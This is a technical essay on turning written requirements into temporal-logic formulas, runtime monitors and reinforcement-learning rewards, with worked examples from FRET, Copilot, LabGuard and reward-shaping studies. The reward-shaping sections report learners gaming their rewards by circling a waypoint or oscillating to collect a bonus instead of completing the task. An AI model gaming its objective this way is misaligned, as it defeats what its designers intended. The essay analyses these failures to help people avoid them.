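| Field | English | FRETish |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | While flying | in flight mode |
| Condition | if the airspeed is below 100 m/s | if airspeed < 100 |
| Component | the autopilot | the aircraft |
| Obligation | shall | shall |
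| Timing | within 10 seconds | within 10 seconds |
| Response | increase the airspeed to at least 100 m/s | satisfy (airspeed >= 100) |

The unit has disappeared, so 100 is now in whatever unit the airspeed sensor uses. If the sensor reports knots, the threshold falls to about 51 m/s. "Aircraft" has also replaced "autopilot", and "satisfy" has replaced "increase", so a pilot lowering the nose or a sudden headwind can fulfil the requirement. This matters when an engineer is testing the autopilot, because the monitor reports no violation whenever a pilot makes up for the autopilot's failure. Writing "autopilot" in the component field wouldn't fix this, since the formula FRET generates refers only to the airspeed and the flight mode.

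That formula, whose operators refer to the past, is long mainly because one part of it occurs four times. Names for the parts make it readable:

- Start: flight mode begins at this step.
- Drop: the airspeed is below 100, and either it was not below 100 one step ago or flight mode has just begun.
- Check: O[=10](Drop) → O[<10](Start ∨ airspeed ≥ 100)

O[=10](*p*) means that *p* was true exactly ten steps ago, and O[<10](*p*) that it was true at least once in the last ten steps, including the present one. Check therefore requires that if the speed dropped ten steps ago, the aircraft has reached 100 since then, unless a new flight has begun in the meantime. During a flight, the main part of the formula is:

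Check S (Check ∧ Start)

The operator S means "since", so this part of the formula requires Check to have been true when the flight began and at every step since. Another part uses the operator H ("always so far") to require the same of every earlier flight.

Suppose the speed drops below 100 at step 20. The monitor raises an alarm at step 30 only if the speed stays below 100 from step 21 through step 30. The English requirement left open whether the aircraft must hold that speed or only reach it once, and the FRETish version requires only that it reach it once. An aircraft that repeatedly spends ten steps below 100 and then one step at 100 therefore never causes an alarm. FRET does show the user a diagram of the ten-second window, with a note that the response must hold at least once within it, so an attentive engineer could notice the choice.

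The English wording also varies. In NASA slides about the same example, Perez (2023) requires the autopilot to bring the airspeed "above 100m/s in less than 10 seconds". An aircraft that returns to exactly 100 m/s, or takes exactly ten seconds, violates that requirement but satisfies the formula.

The engineer next fills in a table that gives each variable a data type and marks it as an input, an output or an internal variable that the monitor computes from others. In the example, `flight` is internal and is defined as `altitude > 0.0`. If altitude means height above sea level, the monitor treats an aeroplane parked at a mountain airport as flying. If it means height above the ground, a sensor error of a few centimetres has the same effect. Either way, the monitor raises an alarm for a stationary aeroplane, as it would if a translator had left out "while flying", even though every earlier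 step kept those words.

Ogma, another NASA tool, converts the formula symbol by symbol into Copilot, a language for writing monitors. In Copilot every variable is a stream, which is a sequence with one value per step. The line `airspeed = extern "airspeed" Nothing` declares that the airspeed comes from outside the monitor. The formula becomes a stream of true and false values, and the last line attaches a handler to it:

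`trigger "handlerpropAvoidStall" (not propAvoidStall) []`

Copilot compiles this program to C. The C header file declares the variables `flight` and `airspeed`, the handler and a function called `step`. Each time the surrounding application calls `step`, every stream advances by one value. These declarations don't give the monitor a clock, so it can only count calls, and ten seconds become ten calls. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* that Copilot leaves the time between steps to the application. The ten-second window shrinks to one second if the application calls `step` ten times a second, and grows to twenty seconds if it calls `step` every two seconds. Copilot monitors can also run whenever new data arrives, so ten steps need not correspond to any fixed time.

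The printed excerpts are slightly inconsistent. The Copilot program treats the airspeed as a double-precision number, while the C header declares it as single-precision. The header also lists `flight` as supplied by the application, although the table defines it from the altitude. Perez and colleagues may have simplified the code for print. But if the application does supply `flight`, the table's definition has no effect, and whoever writes the application decides what counts as flying.

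### The alarm that stayed on

Perez and colleagues tested the monitor in the flight simulator X-Plane. They raised the aircraft's angle of attack until it stalled, which also lowered its airspeed. The alarm came on after the airspeed had been below the threshold for ten seconds, and it stayed on after the aircraft had recovered.

This follows from the formula. Once Check has been false at a single step, it can never again be true that Check has held at every step since the flight began. When the flight ends, the "always so far" part keeps the formula false. The alarm therefore means that a violation has occurred at some time, and a second stall on the same flight would not change it. This verdict is correct for the whole trace and suits a log, but a pilot probably wants an alarm about the present speed. Copilot also calls the handler at every step where the formula is false, so a handler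 that opens the throttle would keep opening it after the recovery unless its programmer prevents this.

The aircraft had already stalled when the alarm came on. The requirement permits up to ten seconds of low speed, so its monitor can report a failed recovery but can't warn of a stall in time. An aircraft can also stall at a higher speed if its angle of attack is too high, which the requirement doesn't cover.

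The evidence for FRET's translation comes mainly from testing. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a test framework that systematically compared FRETish requirements with their formulas on finite traces up to a certain length. A machine-checked proof for all traces was still in progress. Perez and colleagues generated monitors for two industrial control problems from Lockheed Martin and fed random inputs to the controllers. The results agreed with earlier model-checking results, and random testing found violations within seconds in some cases where the model checkers had run out of time. Because both methods started from the same FRETish text, their agreement supports the later steps but couldn't have exposed a mistake in the FRETish.

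### What a monitor can decide from a finite trace

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) study a version of LTL with three verdicts for such partial traces, using computer-checked proofs. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise.

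| Formula | When the verdict becomes "true" | When it becomes "false" |
|---|---|---|
| X(Red) | At the second step, if red is on | At the second step, if red is off |
| G(¬Stall) | Never | At the first stall |
| F(Landed) | On landing | Never |
| Red U Blue | When blue comes on, if red was on until then | When both are off before blue has come on |
| G(F(Red)) ∨ X(Blue) | At the second step, if blue is on | Never |
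| G(call → F(arrive)) | Never | Never |

No monitor can refute F(Landed), because an aircraft that has not landed yet may still land later. No monitor can confirm G(¬Stall) either, because the aircraft may still stall after any period without a stall.

Researchers disagree about which formulas count as monitorable, and Amjad and colleagues arrange the competing definitions by strength. The strictest requires every trace to produce a verdict after finitely many steps. Of these six formulas, only X(Red) meets it. Red U Blue fails because red might stay on forever. A more common definition, from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, requires only that a verdict remain possible whatever has happened so far. The first four formulas meet it, and so does any combination of such formulas using "and", "or" and "not". The weakest definition requires only one possible trace that leads to a verdict. The fifth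 formula meets only this definition, because if the second step passes without a blue light, no verdict can follow.

The lift requirement, G(call → F(arrive)), meets none of them. Whatever has happened so far, the lift may still answer every call, or it may leave the next one unanswered forever. Many requirements have this form. Adding a deadline solves the problem, because a monitor can observe that a lift has missed a 60-second limit. But if the original sentence has no deadline, the stakeholder has to supply one. An engineer who picks a number to make the monitor work may forbid behaviour that the stakeholder would accept.

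FRET's default timing is "eventually", which makes it easy to accidentally write a formula that no finite trace can refute. This default left the engine controller's requirements without a time limit. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) review four projects in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* and list "eventually" among the three kinds of timing they used most. One of their requirements is that a robot arm for capturing spent rocket stages must grasp its target, with no time limit. An arm that never grasps the target has failed, but no finite trace refutes the formula unless somebody decides when the attempt is over.

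Some monitors give a provisional verdict instead of "unknown" by evaluating the formula as if the trace ended at the current step. Amjad and colleagues show that this verdict can be arbitrary, using the example of a steadily blinking light and the formula G(F(On)), which requires the light to keep coming on. The verdict is true whenever the light is on and false whenever it is off, even though the light keeps blinking in the same way.

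The airspeed requirement has a deadline, so a monitor can detect a violation but never confirm that the requirement holds. Copilot's stream has only two values, and "true" means only that no violation has happened yet. If the monitor reports no violation a second after the speed drops, the aircraft may still fail to recover.

### Proofs about the monitor's code

A monitor can also give wrong verdicts because its compiler has a bug. Scott and colleagues describe CopilotVerifier, which runs alongside the Copilot compiler and tries to prove, for each monitor separately, that the C code behaves exactly like the Copilot program. To cover runs of any length, it must show that the two start with matching stored values, that values matching before a step also match after it, and that both call the same handlers with the same arguments at each step.

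The example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures is below 18°C and off when it is above 21°C. The solver had to prove 5 statements about the initial values and 44 about a single step, 30 of which ruled out reads or writes outside the code's five-element array.

The verifier's developers ran it on examples from Copilot's test suite and found several bugs in Copilot. Some let the generated code access memory unsafely, and others made it compute the wrong result. In Copilot, for example, the sign of 0 is 0, but the generated C code returned 1. A monitor that took the sign of an aircraft's vertical speed would have treated level flight as a climb. Copilot's maintainers have fixed all the reported bugs. The verifier took just under a year to build, far less work than earlier projects that verified a whole compiler.

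A proof for each monitor, instead of general trust in the compiler, makes the step from a Copilot program to C code nearly lossless. The proofs don't cover Ogma's translation into Copilot, the handlers or how often the application calls `step`.

Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, look for errors in the monitor's specification instead. They extend Lola, a language similar to Copilot that engineers use for unmanned aircraft, so that an engineer can add statements that should always hold and a solver tries to prove them. In one example, the monitor can command a drone to brake on the runway, open its parachute or climb for another landing attempt, and it must never issue two of these commands at once. The solver can prove this only on the assumption that a landing drone is always inside its permitted area. If wind carries the drone outside during a landing,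 the monitor might issue the climb and parachute commands at the same time.

When Dauer and colleagues applied the method to specifications based on interviews with aviation experts, they found safety-critical errors. Some were wrong default values for moments when no earlier reading exists, and others were mistakes in the algorithm that caused unexpected patterns over time. An introductory example in the paper also seems to contain an error. A stream called `position` should count the steps, but as printed it copies its previous value without adding 1, so it stays at 0. Another stream divides by `position + 1` to compute an average, so it always divides by 1, and a compiler would translate both streams exactly as written.

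### From variable names to sensors

Variable names in FRET are completely arbitrary, as Dutle and colleagues point out in their work connecting FRET to ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones. Somebody therefore has to match each name to a real signal before a monitor can run. A proof about the code cannot show that this match is correct, for example that the variable `airspeed` contains the airspeed.

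Their example requires a drone to stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from an intruding aircraft. The FRETish version compares two variables, `horizontal_intruder_distance` and `vertical_intruder_distance`, with these limits. The change from "at least" in the English to "greater than" hardly matters, but it matters more which aircraft the variables describe when several are nearby. If they always describe the horizontally closest one, the monitor can miss a second aircraft that is slightly further away but at the drone's height.

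Connection errors also affect tools that check a design before it runs. Wang, Farrell and colleagues studied CoCoSim, a NASA tool that attaches FRET's formulas to models of control systems, in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025). They traced some of its limitations to faulty connections with the model and to numerical approximation. They list matching variables by hand as one of the main obstacles to automating the chain, and propose having a language model do it. That would save work, but a reviewer would still have to check each match.

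Even when the signal is the right one, the monitor receives only samples of it. If the application calls `step` once a second, a half-second recovery can fall between two calls and cause a false alarm. Engineers often smooth noisy readings, so the formula applies to the smoothed values instead of the readings themselves. The thermostat in Scott and colleagues' example starts with five invented readings of 19.5°C. If the first two real readings are 38.2°C and 5.9°C, the average is 23.2°C after the first and 20.5°C after the second. The heating stays off at the second reading, although 5.9°C is far below the limit of 18°C. Leaving it off is sensible if the reading was noise, but not if the room really is that cold.

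Faults can also affect messages on their way from the sensor to the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry from drones can cause spurious readings, which force engineers to tune monitors by hand. The paper proposes a logic for determining which formulas a given fault can affect, and distinguishes four basic faults. The table applies these faults to a simple ban on stalling and to the airspeed requirement, for a monitor that takes one step per message.

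| Fault | G(¬Stall) | Airspeed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrives twice | No effect on the verdict | The ten steps run out sooner, so a false alarm is possible |
| A message is missing | Can hide a stall | Can hide a recovery or delay an alarm |
| Two messages change places | No effect beyond a step's delay | Can move a recovery past the deadline |
| A message has the wrong content | Can hide or invent a stall | Can hide or invent a drop or a recovery |

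Formulas that count steps are more fragile than those that only forbid a state. Tuning a monitor by hand can reduce false alarms, but the running monitor may then no longer match the formula that people reviewed.

### Laboratory rules as runtime guards

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured losses at several points of a similar chain. The system turns written safety rules into monitors for laboratory robots. A language model first converts each rule into a record with six fields: the type of hazard, the substances, the actions the rule covers, the condition to check, the severity and the response. A fixed program then compiles the record into a monitor that can pass, modify or block the robot's next action. For example, the rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach) becomes a monitor for pouring, transferring and mixing.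 It blocks the action if the destination container already holds an incompatible substance.

The data included 203 rules from four kinds of source, such as safety manuals and chemical hazard statements, and paraphrases brought the total to 812. Yang and colleagues trained the model on three kinds of source and tested it on the fourth. It scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule applies to, but the condition it produced matched the reference exactly in only 23.1% of cases. A looser comparison gave 36.7%, which may still be too low because the comparison can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different.

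They then replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios with monitors from different sources. For this comparison, the test rules came from the same sources as the training rules.

| Who or what wrote the records | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| People (the reference records) | 54 | 4 |

The model's monitors missed 29 unsafe scenarios. In 16 of these, the system had no suitable type of monitor, such as one for reactions that release heat, so even the reference records failed. The other 13 misses came from the translation. Given a correct record, the compiled monitors caught every hazard they had a check for, though they raised four false alarms.

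When the rules came from an unfamiliar source, the looser score for conditions fell from 87.5% to 20.4%, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that once the system knows which actions a rule covers, ready-made checks supply much of the rest. This is a strength of the design, but it also suggests that the scenarios hardly test whether a condition's details are right, which would matter in a laboratory with an unusual temperature limit.

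The headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The 39.5% figure comes from monitors that the same language model produced before training, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the robot would be with no monitors. Simple text patterns gave a rate of 34.2% on the same test.

All these experiments took place in simulation, where the monitor can directly read the contents, volume and temperature of every container. A real robot has to infer the contents from labels, cameras or its own records. If a beaker of bleach has the wrong label, the monitor will still let the robot pour in acid, even if the rule was translated perfectly and the compiler was verified.

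## From logical formulas to rewards

A designer can use a formula to build a system as well as to monitor a finished one. The designer turns the formula into a reward, and a learning system finds a policy by trial and error. Most of this translation loses nothing, but intent can be lost when the formula, which a run either satisfies or violates, is converted into a sum of numbers.

### The standard construction

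Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe four steps that most work in this area shares:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time and keeps track of what still matters.
2. The automaton runs alongside the environment, so the learner's state becomes a pair: the state of the environment and the state of the automaton.
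3. The designer attaches a reward to the automaton's accepting moves, which are the ones that count towards satisfying the formula.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

For the lift requirement, G(call → F(arrive)), the automaton needs two states, "no call waiting" and "call waiting". A call moves it to "call waiting", and an arrival moves it back. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in "no call waiting" infinitely often, so the accepting moves are those that end there. As with a monitor, someone has to connect the labels "call" and "arrive" to the right signals.

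The automaton lets rewards depend on past moves as well as the current one. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the designer judges policies by their long-run average reward and bases each reward only on the current move, a car that refuels once and then drives on forever scores the same as a car that never refuels, because the reward from a single visit is averaged over infinitely many steps. With an automaton that counts visits, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step on which the count is one.

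Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, prove that combining the environment with the automaton loses nothing, because a policy with the best chance of making accepting moves forever also has the best chance of satisfying the formula. The rewards must still express the requirement that accepting moves continue forever.

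### How discounting changes the best policy

Alur and colleagues call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The designer usually doesn't know how likely each action is to lead to each next state in the environment (the transition probabilities), so the property must hold whatever those probabilities are.

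Even for the simple formula F(Goal), discounting can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot can take two routes. Route A reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.90 and otherwise never reaches it. Route B always reaches it, at step 20. The formula sets no deadline, so B is better. If the robot receives a reward of 1 on first reaching the goal, discounted learning values an arrival at step *k* at γ<sup>*k*</sup>, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. Route A is then worth 0.90γ and route B γ²⁰.

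| Discount factor γ | Value of route A | Value of route B | Route with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.122 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.818 | A |
| 0.995 | 0.896 | 0.905 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.980 | B |

B wins only if γ¹⁹ exceeds 0.90, which requires a discount factor above about 0.9945. This threshold depends on the environment. If B took 200 steps, or if A succeeded with probability 0.99, the threshold would be about 0.9995. A designer who doesn't know these figures can't tell which discount factor is safe. Discounting adds a preference for speed that the formula doesn't contain. Some stakeholders would share that preference, but then it belongs in the requirement, where somebody can review it.

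A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't solve the problem in general. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward preserves optimality for all transition probabilities, even for F(Goal) and even if the reward may depend on the whole history. Their proof fixes the reward and discount factor first, then chooses the environment. The learner can either go straight for the goal or enter a waiting state. If the waiting state never leads to the goal, going straight is better, so the reward must favor it by some margin. If the waiting state instead has a tiny chance per step of leading to the goal, and the direct attempt occasionally fails, waiting is certain to reach the goal eventually, but so late that its discounted value hardly changes. When both probabilities are small enough, the direct attempt still earns more, although it is now less likely to reach the goal. The two routes show the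 same effect, since even at a discount factor of 0.9999, A earns more again once B takes 1,055 steps or more.

### Choosing a discount factor that is high enough

In any particular environment, a suitable construction works once the discount factor is close enough to 1, and Shao and Kwiatkowska calculate how close. Their rewards also need an upper limit, because a run can make accepting moves for a while and then reach a state where the formula must fail. One of their test environments has accepting squares that are easy to reach but lead to a dead end. The learner can expect at most about ten rewards before reaching it, so a limit of 0.1 per reward and a discount factor of 0.95 are enough. In their tests, the learner failed to find the best policy when they raised the limit to 0.5 or lowered the discount factor to 0.9, while more cautious values than their defaults did no harm.

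This calculation requires knowledge of the environment. If the designer knows only the number of states and the smallest transition probability, the general bounds become extreme. With 100 states and a smallest probability of 0.01, they give a reward limit of 0.0001 and a discount factor of about 0.999999. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues warn in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) that most algorithms for discounted rewards become increasingly unstable as the discount factor approaches 1. A neural network may also fail to distinguish actions whose values hardly differ.

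### Why no fixed amount of training is enough

Some algorithms for discounted rewards have a guarantee called "probably approximately correct". It sets a limit, before training starts, on how many poor policies the learner will produce. The limit depends only on the size of the task and on the accuracy and confidence required. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer this guarantee for safety formulas such as G(¬Stall).

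Suppose an autopilot has two settings. One never stalls the aeroplane, and the other stalls it with probability 0.001 at each step, but nobody knows which is which. After 100 steps with each setting, there is a 90% chance that no stall has occurred. Over an infinite flight, the faulty setting is certain to cause one. More training would expose this fault, but a rarer fault could stay hidden through any amount of training the designer fixes in advance. The guarantee becomes possible again if the designer knows the smallest transition probability in the environment.

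Part of this difficulty comes from judging systems over infinite time. A fault with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring each second will certainly occur eventually, but the chance that it occurs in a one-hour flight is about 1 in 280,000. Many stakeholders would accept this risk, but G(¬Stall) doesn't distinguish the fault from one that occurs every minute.

### Average reward

A designer can avoid discounting by using the long-run average reward per step, which gives late steps the same weight as early ones. If the robot earns 1 for every step after it has reached the goal, route A averages 0.90 and route B averages 1, which are their chances of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues show that this works for every formula that requires reaching a goal or never leaving a safe set.

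A formula such as G(F(Red)), which requires a red light to keep coming on, is harder to translate into rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step the light is on and 0 otherwise. One policy keeps the light on permanently with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks it, for an average reward of 0.9. Another always makes the light blink once every 100 steps, for an average of 0.01. The second policy is certain to satisfy the formula but gets a much lower reward. Alur and colleagues prove that any average-reward scheme that depends only on the labels, here whether the light is on, favors the wrong policy in some environment.

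Le and colleagues solved this in 2024 with a reward that also depends on the environment's states and the learner's actions. It records every transition the learner has seen and uses them to identify loops that would satisfy the formula if repeated forever. The learner then receives a reward of 1 for every step in such a loop, including the steps when the light is off, so a policy that makes the light blink only rarely also averages 1. The rewards stop if the learner departs from the loop's prescribed actions, but discovering new transitions can restart them. This translation preserves optimality for all of LTL. A policy that is nearly best for the reward is also nearly best for the formula, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

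The translation assumes finitely many states that the learner can observe fully, and the memory it needs can grow exponentially. To learn from the average reward, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with factors 1 − 1/*k* for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. From some round onwards, every policy this produces is optimal with probability 1, but the designer doesn't know which round that is.

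Two more recent results bring this theory closer to practice. Kazemi and colleagues give a method for tasks that never restart. It works for formulas that stay true however badly a run begins, in environments where every state can be reached from every other. G(F(Red)) qualifies, but the lift requirement doesn't, because one ignored call violates it for good. Kazemi and colleagues note that putting "eventually" in front of any formula makes it qualify. For the lift, however, the new formula would allow any number of ignored calls as long as the lift became reliable later.

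Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm learns to reach a goal directly, without rewards, by guessing the smallest transition probability and halving the guess at each stage. With probability 1, it produces only optimal policies from some finite stage onwards. They present this as stronger than the 2024 result, although Le and colleagues' theorem already includes a similar statement. They make a clearer advance by tying the stage to properties of the environment and testing the method. On nine standard problems, the policies settled at a median of stage 2. In one of them, the algorithm's bounds on its success began to converge only around stage 16, so a learner may have the right policy long before the bounds confirm it.

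### Changing the logic or limiting the time

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) builds the discounting into the logic. In discounted LTL, a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each trace. With a discount factor λ, F(*p*) is worth λ<sup>*n*</sup> if *p* first holds at step *n*. G(*p*) is worth 1 − λ<sup>*n*</sup> if *p* first fails at step *n*, and 1 if it never fails. This makes the guarantee about poor policies possible. If all operators share one discount factor, an ordinary discounted reward can reproduce the formula's value exactly. If the factors differ, the best policy may need infinite memory.

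By this standard route A is the right choice at λ = 0.99, because "eventually" now means "preferably soon". The translation from formula to reward is now faithful, but the translation from requirement to formula may be worse. Under G(¬Stall) with the same λ, an aeroplane that is certain to stall at step 500 scores 0.993, while one that has a 1% chance of stalling at once and otherwise never stalls scores 0.990. The first aeroplane therefore ranks higher, although most passengers would probably prefer the second.

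Tasks of a fixed length allow a simpler solution. The designer can leave out discounting, which a finite sum doesn't need, and give a reward of 1 at the end of every run that satisfied the formula. The expected reward is then exactly the probability of satisfying the formula. For the airspeed requirement, each simulated flight without a violation would earn one reward at the end. However, formulas about endless behaviour lose their meaning on a finite trace, where, as Alur and colleagues note, G(F(*p*)) and F(G(*p*)) both mean only that *p* holds at the end.

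### Reward shaping

A learner that is rewarded only for success gets no guidance until it succeeds by chance. In an hour-long flight with one-second steps, a single reward is the only feedback on 3,600 decisions. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

The extra rewards can replace the task. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and ends the run, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every visit to a waypoint. At γ = 0.99, a learner that circles and returns to the waypoint every two steps collects

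1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … ≈ 50.3

while a learner that goes on to the goal two steps after the waypoint collects

1 + 10γ² ≈ 10.8

Finishing the task pays better only if the goal is worth more than about 50.3.

Giving the bonus only once stops the circling, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the bonus can still change which path is best. If the direct path to the goal takes 5 steps, it is worth about 9.5. A 10-step detour that passes the waypoint at step 5 is worth about 10.0 with the bonus, so the learner takes the detour, which is twice as long.

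There is a form of shaping that avoids both problems. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising the state is. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

(This F is a reward, not the operator "eventually".) Over a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

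[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The discounted shaping rewards form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate term γ<sup>*t*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After *T* steps, only γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*₀) is left. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, or never ends and the potential is bounded, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). Every policy starts in *s*₀, so shaping changes all their values by the same amount and preserves their order.

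If Φ is 1 at the waypoint and 0 everywhere else, arriving there earns 0.99. Leaving one step later earns −1, which discounting reduces to −0.99, so each visit adds exactly zero. Circling is then worth 0 and reaching the goal is worth 9.8, the same as with no bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in 1999. They also showed that no essentially different form is safe in every environment, as Bahrpeyma explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes potentials from a model that may misjudge a state. Rewards that people tune by hand or that language models write usually don't have this form, so they lack this guarantee.

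### What safe shaping doesn't repair

Safe shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, so it doesn't correct errors in that reward. In the example of the two routes, it lowers both values by Φ(*s*₀), so route A still has the higher value at γ = 0.99. The meaning of the claim that a shaping method "preserves the optimal policy" therefore depends on which reward that policy is optimal for.

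The guarantee also applies only to the optimal policy, while a real project uses whatever policy it has when training stops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the difference on small grid worlds. The learner sees only nearby squares and has to find the single gap in a line of lava, where touching the lava ends the run. They compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal with potentials based on the shortest safe path. They also tried an unsafe bonus, which rewards every step closer to the goal but gives no penalty for moving away. Each row in the table summarises ten training runs in which the learner sees 7 × 7 squares.

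| Extra reward | Average final success | Training runs that never learned | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 of 10 | 23% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Potential from shortest path | 93% | 0 of 10 | 29% |
| Unsafe bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 | 8% |

With the unsafe bonus, the learner moved back and forth to collect it, and it did the same in all ten runs on an easier grid without lava. Both safe potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but only the one that accounts for the lava clearly helped. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over no shaping.

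The condition that makes shaping safe also causes the deaths in lava. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and it must be 0 wherever a run ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, a step into the lava therefore earns an extra reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The discounted extra rewards add up to the same total over a whole run either way, so dying is never the best policy. But early in training, the learner hasn't yet learned what it gives up by dying. This would matter a great deal for a robot that trains in the real world.

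Even the better potential sometimes prevented learning. On the grid without lava, with a smaller field of view, all ten unshaped runs learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did. In those three, the agent went in loops until time ran out. A failed attempt in these runs collected more undiscounted reward than a successful one (about 2.6 against 2.1), and the guarantee covers only the discounted sum. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small reward the potential gives at every step, even for standing still. They shifted the potential so that it penalized standing still, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

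## Rewards and scoring rubrics written directly from a description

Many designers skip the logical formula and start from a description of the task, or just an idea of it. They write the reward as a few lines of code or ask a language model to write it. For tasks such as answering medical questions, where nobody knows how to define a good result in logic, they instead write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses to score each answer. Skipping the formula saves work, but a solver then has no formula to check the reward against. No proof can establish that a weight of 0.5 on smooth steering matches the words "drive safely", so designers mostly judge a reward by watching what a system does after training on it.

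### Tuning by trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each group wrote a weighted sum of measurements, trained a policy, and changed the weights or measurements until the car drove well enough.

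This tuning probably catches obvious faults, such as a car that drives in circles to collect the same reward again. It did not catch bad trade-offs between arriving and crashing. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a whole trip for nine of the rewards. In seven of these, a car that crashes halfway to its destination earns more than one that stays parked.

The other two rewards rank those outcomes correctly but still tolerate far too many crashes. To see how this can happen, suppose a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If *c* is the chance of a crash, driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked when

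10(1 − *c*) − 50*c* = 0

which gives *c* = 1/6. A car that crashes on one trip in seven would therefore score better on the road than in the garage. To keep a car parked unless it crashes less than once in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 100,000. By a rough estimate, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than a drunk American aged 16 or 17 manages, although one of them was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

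A designer may keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because a penalty of 100,000 per crash can teach an agent that is just starting to learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also warn about measurements that the reward leaves out. A reward for progress with no term for comfort does not penalize violent braking.

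### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

A designer who works by trial and error judges each reward with only one learning algorithm and its settings, so the reward may also work badly with any other. Booth, Knox and colleagues measured this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

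The test task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. A reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained learners on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by how long the learners went without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that human participants had written.

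Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last column shows τ converted to the approximate share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, ignoring ties.

| What changed | Rewards | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
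| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| Algorithm, six comparisons | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 | 46% to 63% |

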